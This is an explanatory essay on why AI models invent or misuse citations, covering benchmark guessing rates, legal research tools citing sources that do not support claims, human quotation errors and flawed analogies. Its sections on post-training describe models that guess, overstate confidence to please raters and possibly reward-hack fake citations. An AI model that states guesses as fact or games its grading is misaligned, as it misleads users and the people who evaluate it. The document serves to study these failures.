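*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate", which would be better called a "guessing rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and answers the other 20 partially or not at all, its rate is 50 percent.

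The leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the October rates were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

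These rates can look worse than they are because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and then 2 percent, so OpenAI was evidently measuring something different from these rates. The table below therefore shows both right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The benchmark's score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and the last column shows the score if it subtracted three. That column and some of the other figures are calculated from the published ones.

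| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 67 | about 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has a clear lead under the benchmark's own scoring. With a penalty of 3 points, it would be roughly level with both Gemini models, and Opus 5.5 would fall far behind. The first ranking may be more useful to someone who checks every answer, but for people who can't, a wrong answer may well do more harm than a right one does good.

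These results fit Kalai and colleagues' view that pretraining alone doesn't determine how often a finished model guesses. Gemini 4 Argon gets fewer questions right than Opus 5.5 but guesses far less often. The same model, Carbon, had a guessing rate of 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. The tiny LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8 percent, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to abstain.

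The results don't show that benchmark grading caused the guessing. Rankings have started to change. Artificial Analysis's (2026) main index now gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5 percent to not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gains on an earlier version of the index to fewer hallucinations. But OpenAI rose in the current index with GPT-6.2 Astra even though its guessing rate went up from 50 to 59 percent. A developer can still climb the ranking with a model that guesses more if it improves enough elsewhere.

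The benchmark also tests general factual questions, not requests for references. A model might decline to answer a question about company law and still invent an article when someone asks for a source.

### Models that abstain or search

Kalai and colleagues argue that the lower bound does not make hallucination inevitable, though it is sometimes read that way. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound would not constrain this system because it would be badly calibrated in their sense, with a large δ.

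Post-training can also make δ large. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore explains why base models invent references, but it sets no minimum error rate for the assistants that people use. Whether an assistant abstains when it should depends on its post-training. Pretraining helps little with this, because published reference lists contain almost no examples of writers admitting that they don't know a title.

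A model that can search can copy the hoist-cable article's title once it finds the article, which is probably why fabrications were so rare in Shin and colleagues' cardiology reviews. But Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about grading still applies to such systems, because when a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

### Tests or human raters

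DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, post-training in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model toward those they prefer. DeVilling argues that raters like full, polished answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure. In one example, a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologized when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock.

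This differs from the argument about grading because a rater, unlike a benchmark, may reward answers that merely seem right. A 10 percent chance of success is realistic for a paper that a model partly remembers, but a wholly invented title has practically no chance of matching a real one. On a right-or-wrong test, the invented title would score zero, the same as abstaining. A rater who doesn't look it up might still prefer the answer that includes it. DeVilling's explanation therefore seems to fit wholly invented references better, although a model that learned to guess on test questions could also guess at references.

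However, DeVilling's evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from earlier studies of what raters prefer, not from an experiment that varied the raters and counted the fabrications. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognize many of those without looking anything up, but it is harder to tell without checking whether an unfamiliar title is real.

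Pretraining probably explains why a model doesn't know a paper's title, and post-training largely determines whether it invents one. For current assistants, post-training looks like the larger part of the problem, because models of similar ability differ so much in how often they guess. The evidence is still incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. The study proposes to separate them by comparing requests for obscure but real papers with requests that have no correct answer.

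Whichever cause is larger, a model can be well calibrated and still mislead, as DeVilling points out. For example, it may be 70 percent confident in each of 50 answers and get 35 right, but state all 50 without hedging. The problem is worse with references, because a writer can add "probably" to a sentence, while the standard formats have no way to mark a title or a coauthor as a guess.

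## Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. The hoist answer cited *Haseldine*, a real ruling on negligent repairs, for a rule about defects the victim knew of. Tay calls this kind of error "citation unfaithfulness", some legal researchers call answers that contain it "misgrounded", and medical editors call it a "quotation error". These unsupported citations are harder to catch than invented ones, because a reader who looks up the source will find it.

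### How a source can fall short

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) used 202 legal questions to test three research products sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database before answering. Their mistakes include most of the ways a real source can fail to support a claim.

Sometimes the cited source does not address the claim. Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada trial court decision for a rule about when appeal courts may change an award of attorney's fees, but the decision contains only the standard that trial courts use when they grant fees. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of Bankruptcy Rule 4007 under which certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning roughly that a court has no power to excuse a late filing. Readers can still find the rule itself, so this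 is an unsupported citation rather than a fabricated reference.

A source can also contradict the claim it is cited for. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the view that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Court held the opposite. This mistake is easy to make with court opinions because judges usually describe the losing side's argument before rejecting it. The same tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was.

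Other sources are out of date. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled the case behind it, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 2022. The answer linked to a later case that describes *Casey*, not to *Casey* itself. No court has overturned that later case, so a lawyer who checked only whether it was still good law would have found nothing wrong. In science, the equivalent is citing a retracted paper, which Tay calls a "zombie citation".

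Finally, a source may have less authority than the answer implies. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. Those words appear in the opinion, but the judge was describing an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game. Dissents, trial court rulings and agency web pages can also mislead if an answer presents them as binding law.

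Some answers go wrong in more than one way. Lexis+ AI relied on a case called *Arturo D.* for a rule about searching cars and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

### Thirty days or sixty

A source that supports something slightly narrower than the claim is probably the hardest to spot. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether there are 30 days to appeal the judgment, which was entered on May 1, 2026. The chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

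That rule is real and current, and it does set a 30-day appeal deadline for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, as in this case. Someone who asked in mid-June would conclude that it was too late and might give up an appeal they could still file until the end of the month.

Taranukhin and Shwartz describe support as a relation among three things, written W(c, a, k). Here c is the claim, a is the authority offered for it, and k is the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the type of user. The relation holds when the authority meets five conditions:

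- it exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in that context;
- it is current on the date in question;
- it has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists and is current, binding law, but it doesn't support the answer because it doesn't apply to a case against a federal agency.

The relation has to include the context because the same claim and citation can be right for one person and wrong for another. If the opponent had been a private company, the chatbot's answer would have been correct. Checking the citation against the text of the rule would not reveal the error, because "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit" is a fair description of the rule. The error is in inferring "you have 30 days" from it. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant has an exception that applies to the user's case.

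Retrieval may not prevent this. Magesh and colleagues point out that most search systems pick documents by how similar their text is to the query, and a general rule and its exception use much the same words. Even when the system finds the exception, the model may have been trained on far more text about the general rule and apply that rule instead.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels for grading answers, four of which cover the failures described so far. "No address" means the source does not address the claim, "contradiction" means it refutes the claim, and "out of scope" means it does not apply because of its date, jurisdiction or status. "Partial support" means the source supports only a narrower claim, as in the deadline answer.

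The other three labels keep graders from being too strict. A source gives "direct support" if it states the claim and the user's situation meets its conditions, but it can also give "inferential support" through a definition or a cross-reference. "Unsettled" applies when valid sources conflict. A lawyer may also cite a dissent or argue from analogy to ask a court to change the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz count that as warranted if the answer describes current law accurately, marks the proposal as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

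They would label only "consequential" claims, those that could change what the user does. Deadlines are an obvious case, especially for people without a lawyer. A lawyer can look up the rule and notice the next paragraph, while someone representing themselves may take the chatbot's answer as the best guidance available. According to a 2022 study that Taranukhin and Shwartz cite, low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

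### Eighteen handwritten answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their scheme on six questions, including the appeal against the federal agency and its private-company variant. They wrote three answers to each question themselves instead of asking a model. In the first, they stated the usual rule and relied on real, relevant material. In the second, they refused to help. In the third, they either gave only what the source supported, along with the condition under which it applied, or asked for the missing facts. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority.

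All 18 passed the tests for whether the sources existed and were relevant. The usual-rule answer failed the support test on five of the six questions, passing only on the private-company appeal, where the usual rule was correct. The refusals made no unsupported claims, but they lost marks for withholding help that the law did support, such as the 60-day limit, so a model can't score well by declining everything.

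The pilot shows that the labels can be applied and that they separate answers that simpler checks would treat alike. It can't show how common the failure is, because Taranukhin and Shwartz deliberately wrote the faulty answers, and the rate of five failures in six reflects their choice of questions. They also labeled the answers themselves, and independent lawyers might disagree about the harder cases.

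They acknowledge these limits and propose a follow-up with real systems, 20 to 50 questions and two annotators for each answer. They also say their proposal would be less urgent if their labels rarely changed the verdicts of existing tests. This kind of study would take much more work than a search for invented titles, which may be one reason figures on fabricated references are so much easier to find. They estimate that a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

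### Credit for someone else's idea

Some citations lead to a relevant source but credit the wrong person. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) warn about writers who cite famous figures and overlook the original source. They argue that this misattributes the idea and reveals a poor grasp of the field. They think it mostly harms people who already get too little credit. They point out that research led by women gets fewer citations than comparable research led by men, and that original work by beginners and outsiders gets fewer than follow-up work by established researchers.

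Whether such a citation supports a claim depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a little-known researcher discovers that a certain coating makes cables last longer, and a famous engineer repeats the finding in a textbook. The textbook may adequately support the sentence "This coating makes cables last longer", but it does not support "The engineer discovered that this coating makes cables last longer". Citing the textbook for either sentence denies the discoverer the recognition that, on Merton's account, a reference is supposed to give.

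A language model that answers from memory will probably favor famous names, since GPT-4.1 recalled heavily cited papers much more accurately than obscure ones in Niimi's test. Radu and Rocher argue why this matters but don't measure how often it happens. People were giving famous names too much credit long before chatbots. Merton called the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew.

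### Error rates of legal research tools

LexisNexis has advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. They point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even if the case was irrelevant. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case by another judge.

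Their own definition is broader. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was true but cited a source that did not support it. For example, it is true that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, to support this would count as a hallucination. They called an answer incomplete if it refused, missed the question or made a correct statement without citing anything. The last column below is calculated from their results, excluding incomplete answers.

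| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as good as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often failed to give a full answer. It searches practice guides rather than case law. GPT-4 answered the same questions without any search and hallucinated 43 percent of the time. Retrieval evidently helped, but Magesh and colleagues found that when the Westlaw and Practical Law tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

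None of these figures measures how often citations fail to support their claims. The researchers judged support only for answers that were otherwise correct. They counted answers that got the law wrong by misreading a real case together with those that got it wrong without citing anything. They also scored each answer as a whole, so one bad sentence was enough to count against it. This probably put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

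The questions were harder than everyday research in some respects, since 70 concerned points on which courts differ or the law has changed, and 22 contained a false assumption. But the tools also hallucinated often on general questions, including some from bar exam practice materials, and they were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions. The grading seems fairly reliable, as another reader who graded 48 answers without seeing the original labels agreed with 85.4 percent of them.

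The larger problem with these results is their age, since the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Another LLRX article, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), finds that each generation of models has fairly consistently improved on the last. The rates of 17 to 33 percent are therefore best treated as a baseline for 2024, and current products probably do better.

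It is uncertain how much better newer models are at citing sources that support their claims, because a model that invents fewer sources doesn't necessarily choose better ones. In the Thai test of statute citations, the newest models almost never invented a section but often cited sections that the court had not relied on. This is only indirect evidence, since a section that the court didn't use may still support what the model wrote. But it suggests that a model can nearly stop inventing sources and still often choose the wrong ones.

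### How often people do it

Human authors also cite sources that do not support their claims. Medical researchers have been counting these errors since the 1980s by comparing statements in published articles with the sources cited. An error is major if the source does not support the statement at all. One early study found an article that claimed immediate memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors do not affect the main point, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

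*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4 percent, with major errors at 11.9 percent. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations and estimated a total error rate of 16.9 percent, with major errors at 8.0 percent.

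The lower figures come mostly from a change of denominator; authors had not become more careful. An article may cite the same reference several times, on average 1.56 times in these studies, and each use can be right or wrong. The 2015 review mostly divided the errors by the number of references, while the update divided them by the number of in-text citations. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the total error rate came to 17.0 percent. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5 percent instead of about 24.

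The newer estimate may be somewhat low. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the denominator for 22 studies that reported only the number of references, and those studies averaged 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the other 24. Results vary so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. Baethge and Jergas found no sign of improvement across four decades.

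The 8 percent of major errors in medicine cannot be compared directly with the 17 to 33 percent for the legal tools, because the medical figure is a share of individual citations and the legal one is a share of whole answers. The difference does not show that the software is two to four times worse. If each citation had an 8 percent chance of a major error, independently of the others, an answer with five citations would have a 34 percent chance of containing at least one. A tool with the same rate of major errors per citation as medical authors could therefore match the worst result in the legal test.

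Other differences make the software look worse or better than it is. The legal figures include false statements with no citation, which the medical studies didn't count. The medical articles had typically been through peer review and editing, while nobody had corrected the tools' answers before the researchers graded them. The subjects differ too, and court rulings may be easier or harder to misread than clinical trials. These studies can't show whether people or retrieval systems represent sources more accurately.

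The medical studies also counted citations that credit the wrong people. In 5.3 percent of cases, the cited paper, often a review article, only repeated a finding from another source. Many researchers treat this as an error, partly because the credit goes to the people who wrote the review instead of those who produced the data. Human authors made these citations, which are close to what Radu and Rocher fear from language models.

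In an earlier study by Baethge, 21 percent of the wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message, 74 percent were of intermediate importance, and 5 percent were negligible. Language models are trained on this literature and search it, so they may repeat its mistakes even when they copy a published sentence and its reference faithfully. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

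## What makes an analogy misaligned

Fixing the citations in the hoist answer would not fix its comparison with the ginger beer case, because the worker could inspect the cable but the customer could not see the snail. Any two cases differ in many ways, though, and some differences would not matter to any court, such as whether the injury happened in a warehouse or a café. To call an analogy misaligned, we need a way to tell which differences matter.

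### Relations and surface features

Counting shared features doesn't show whether an analogy is good, as the psychologist Gentner (1983) explained in *Structure-Mapping*. The analogy between batteries and reservoirs is good because both store energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would work equally well with a square battery.

In Gentner's theory, people interpret an analogy by pairing objects in the source with objects in the target, such as the sun with an atom's nucleus and a planet with an electron. They discard *attributes*, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), and try to carry over *relations*, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, which Gentner called the systematicity principle. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet,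 but only "more massive" carries over to the atom, because mass helps explain which body revolves around which and heat does not.

The ginger beer comparison meets this standard fairly well. In both cases, a manufacturer sells a product with a defect that causes an injury, so the cases share a chain of relations. But the answer leaves out the relation in *Donoghue* between the customer's inability to inspect the bottle and the manufacturer's duty. That relation has no counterpart in the worker's case. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) note in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* that when the matches are interconnected, one significant failure can invalidate the whole analogy.

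Paul Bartha argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a closer structural match can make an argument weaker. For example, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the comparison gives more support to life on ancient Mars. Surface features can also be good evidence. Archaeologists interpreted odd marks on ancient Peruvian pots as signs of ownership because potters in Peru use such marks that way today.

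Surface features also affect which source people think of. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes in her review, Trench and Minervino asked people who had seen films such as *Jurassic Park* to make a persuasive analogy for a new situation. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. This tendency can help, since things that look alike often work alike. It would have helped with the hoist, which looks much more like the crane in *Farr* than like a bottle.

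### Known similarities, known differences and open questions

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse analyzed scientific analogies using terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities between source and target, and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Someone arguing by analogy picks one of these neutral features and concludes that the target probably has it too, or at least that the idea deserves investigation.

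When the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterfall in 1824, he separated the similarities he claimed from one he had not established. As Gentner and Jeziorski recount, he argued that a waterfall's power depends on the height of the fall and the amount of water, and an engine's power on the temperature difference and the amount of heat. A waterfall's power is also exactly proportional to its height, but for heat, Carnot wrote that "we do not know whether it is proportional" and left the question for later. The hoist answer is much less careful because it omits a known difference.

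Hesse also proposed three requirements for an acceptable analogy:

- The source and the target share observable similarities.
- In the source, the known similarities are causally related to the feature that the argument carries over.
- The known differences do not include any of the source's essential properties or causal relations.

Bartha considers these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but his argument was still a good reason to do the experiment. An analogy can also be reasonable despite an essential difference. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the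 largest volume. This suggestion is reasonable even though rectangles and boxes differ in an obviously essential way. Which differences count as essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn.

Bartha starts from the conclusion of an analogy and sets two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over to the target. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

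Some comparisons fail the first condition. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for line segments, and swans of one color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do. The ginger beer comparison meets the first condition because the House of Lords explained what the manufacturer's duty rested on, but it fails the second because, under that explanation, the chance to inspect is a critical difference. Misaligned analogies usually follow this pattern, and they can be persuasive because the connection in the source is real.

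### Distinguishing a precedent

Lawyers distinguish a precedent by finding critical differences between it and the case at hand. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) turned this procedure into exact rules to test language models. The models listed the differences perfectly but usually failed to identify which ones mattered.

A *factor* is a legally relevant fact that favors either the plaintiff, who is suing, or the defendant. A case is a set of factors plus a winner. Call the new case's factors F₁, the precedent's factors F₂ and the precedent's winner o₂, and let s(f) be the side that factor f favors. A factor is a *distinction* if it meets either of these conditions:

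- It favors the precedent's winner, and only the precedent has it (f ∈ F₂, f ∉ F₁, s(f) = o₂).
- It favors the precedent's loser, and only the new case has it (f ∈ F₁, f ∉ F₂, s(f) ≠ o₂).

Differences in the other direction don't count, because they make the precedent's result even more fitting for the new case.

To find out which distinctions matter, Zhang and colleagues link factors to broader legal *concerns*, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep its information secret. Each link is strong or weak, and a path with any weak link is weak. A factor gives a concern *effective support* if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and no opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to that concern. The remaining definitions follow:

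- *Emphasizing*: a lawyer can emphasize a distinction if it effectively supports one side on some concern and the other case has no effective support for that side on it.
- *Downplaying*: a lawyer can downplay a distinction if, on some concern it supports, the other case has a different factor that effectively supports the same side.
- *Significant distinction*: a distinction that a lawyer can emphasize and cannot downplay.

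The paper's numbered definitions of emphasizing and downplaying cover only a factor that the new case lacks, so the wording here follows the paper's instructions to the models, which cover both kinds of distinction. If a distinction involves only one concern, a lawyer can either emphasize it or downplay it. If it involves several, a lawyer may be able to emphasize it on one concern while the opponent downplays it on another, in which case the distinction isn't significant.

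### A secret told to outsiders

Suppose a company sued a former employee for taking a trade secret and won. The company had security measures and had required outsiders to keep what it told them confidential. A second company now brings a similar claim and relies on that precedent. It also has security measures, but it told outsiders its secret without requiring confidentiality.

Both cases have the factor "security measures", which favors the plaintiff. "Restricted disclosures" also favors the plaintiff, who won the precedent, and the new case lacks it, so it is a distinction. "Disclosure to outsiders" favors the defendant, the losing side in the precedent, and only the new case has it, so it is a distinction as well. (This assumes that restricted disclosures don't also count as "disclosure to outsiders". If they did, the cases would share that factor and only the missing restrictions would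 distinguish them.)

Suppose all three factors are strongly linked to one concern, whether the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. The new plaintiff can downplay the missing restrictions by pointing to its security measures, which support it on the same concern. It can't downplay the disclosure this way, because nothing in the precedent favored the defendant on secrecy. Of the two differences, only the disclosure is therefore a significant distinction.

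The result changes under different assumptions. If the link from security measures is weak, the disclosure blocks it and leaves the new plaintiff with no effective support on secrecy. The missing restrictions then become significant too. Alternatively, the first company might also have revealed its secret to the defendant during negotiations and still won. If that lapse has a strong link to the same concern, the new plaintiff can cite it to downplay the disclosure.

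| Assumption | Missing restrictions | Disclosure to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| All links strong | Not significant | Significant |
| Weak link from security measures | Significant | Significant |
| All links strong, and the precedent included a lapse in negotiations | Not significant | Not significant |

Under either of the first two assumptions, telling the second company that it is in the same position as the first would be a misaligned analogy. The definitions make the reasoning explicit, but the result depends on which links someone draws and which factors they choose, and both take judgment. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) point out in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* that the same precautions may count as adequate security or as none, depending on how strict a standard the court applies.

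Bench-Capon and Atkinson also use these three factors in an example that exposes a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' rules. In the example, the precedent, *Bryce*, has only the security measures, and the new case has all three factors. The disclosure distinguishes the new case, but the plaintiff can reply that the restrictions cancel it out, and the court decides whether the restrictions are strong enough. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, with strong links, the disclosure would be significant even if every outsider had promised confidentiality. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's version seems closer to how a lawyer would argue.

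### Metaphors, examples and citations

A comparison can be misaligned only if someone uses it to support a conclusion. "My lawyer is a shark" normally just describes the lawyer. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) sets out a theory in which such a sentence puts the lawyer in a category of vicious, aggressive beings. Pointing out that lawyers don't have gills would not be a relevant objection. But if someone argues that the lawyer will press harder once the other side offers to settle, because sharks attack when they smell blood, the metaphor has become an argument from analogy. Description and argument can be hard to tell apart in practice. Science-Education-Research's *Layers of complexity in unfolding meaning in a popular science text* notes that a comparison may seem to belong to a different category when read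 in its wider context.

An example is an instance of a general claim. In 1690 the chemist Robert Boyle argued that many tiny moving bodies can together have large effects, and described ants carrying off a heap of eggs and wind stripping a tree. Gentner and Jeziorski observe that these were both instances of his principle and analogies for particles too small to see. A court case can also be used as an example or an analogy. The true statement "Manufacturers sometimes have to compensate people injured by their products, as in *Donoghue*" uses the case as an example, while "This manufacturer must compensate you, as in *Donoghue*" uses it as an analogy.

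A citation is unsupported when the source does not support the claim it is cited for. If an answer cites *Donoghue* for a rule that manufacturers must pay for every injury, anyone who reads the decision can see the mistake without knowing about the hoist. If the answer states the rule correctly but then says that the worker is in the customer's position, the reader has to know the facts of both cases to see the mistake. One sentence can contain both errors.

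### Hard cases

Teaching analogies are often right about one feature and wrong about another. The pressure difference across a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant, just as the voltage across a wire equals the current times the resistance. A student can correctly infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current if the resistance stays the same, but would be wrong to infer that electricity will pour out of a cut wire as water does from a cut pipe. The plumbing analogy is sound for the first inference and misaligned for the second, so judging it as a whole makes little sense. Science-Education-Research's *Beware of phantom metaphors* advises teachers to explore with their students both how the two things being compared are alike and how they are not.

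A sound analogy can also come with a false claim about its legal force. Bench-Capon and Atkinson write that when no precedent settles how to weigh two factors, a judge may consider how another area of law, such as contract law, resolves a similar conflict. Suppose a chatbot finds a contract case that is alike in every relevant respect and tells the user that the court must follow it in a trade-secret dispute. The analogy is sound, but the case does not support the word "must", so the citation is unsupported unless "must" is changed to "could".

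Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a waterfall is the best-known example of a flawed analogy with a true conclusion. He concluded that there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given flow of heat between two temperatures. *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'* (Erlichson, 1999) credits him with founding the second law even though he relied on the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid. On that theory, as much heat leaves an engine as enters it, just as a mill passes on all its water. In fact, the engine turns some of the heat into work. According to Science-Education-Research's *heat engines are like water mills*, the physicist Rudolf Clausius abandoned the comparison. He and William Thomson derived Carnot's result from a new premise.

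Gentner and Jeziorski present Carnot's analogy as a model of careful reasoning, and it would have passed Bartha's test in 1824, when physicists generally believed that heat was conserved. But his argument for the maximum depended on heat being conserved like the water in a waterfall, which it isn't. The analogy was therefore misaligned, even though his conclusion was true and nobody could have blamed him for the mistake at the time. Anyone who used it to work out how much heat comes out of the engine would have got the wrong answer.

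Experts may also disagree about whether an analogy is good. Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets divided two later philosophers. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we know so little about the properties that might matter, while Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because its conclusion is so modest. They may have been judging different conclusions, since a comparison too weak to make life probable can still be a reason to look for it. A critic who called the argument misaligned would have to name a difference on which life depends. Mill's complaint was that we don't know enough to do that, so "contested" is a fairer label. A language model that changed Reid's "not unreasonable" to "probably" would produce a claim that neither Mill nor Stebbing supported.

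## How well language models draw analogies

There is much less evidence on analogies than on references, because researchers can check thousands of references against a catalogue, but someone has to judge each analogy. Most of the evidence on analogies comes from puzzles, school lessons and simplified court cases. None of the main studies counts misaligned analogies in real legal opinions or medical summaries, so there is no rate for expert writing to compare with the fabrication rates for references.

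### Scrambled alphabets

The early tests used puzzles with agreed answers. In one, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy puzzle, including this one. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy without any direct training.

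*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) repeated the letter puzzles and found similar scores, then tested whether the models depended on material that resembled their training text. The study scrambled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the models the new order. On simple puzzles, people still did well, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. The models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, so they had not simply misunderstood the new order. On harder puzzles, people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

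In number puzzles, moving the blank from its usual corner worsened the models' performance but not the people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In story puzzles, the models' answers depended on the order of the options.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, describe a 2025 reply by Webb and coauthors, who let models run code to help with steps such as counting. Scores on scrambled alphabets improved, and Webb and coauthors took this as support for their original view.

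Long and colleagues then tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each, all in one scrambled alphabet. Half the puzzles used neighboring letters and half used every second letter. GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of the neighboring-letter puzzles and 97 percent of the second-letter ones. Kimi-K3 solved 91 and 85 percent, and GLM-5.3 only 59 and 30 percent. In an earlier study, people solved 51.5 percent of puzzles like the second-letter ones. Lewis and Mitchell's objection was fair for the models they tested, but the best models can now solve puzzles in a scrambled alphabet.

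Newer models can also find parallels in prose. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models rate 20 short stories by how closely each paralleled a given story. Two stories counted as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb, even when the characters and settings differed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82, and two small Llama models about 0.35, on a scale where 1 means every true parallel ranks above every other story.

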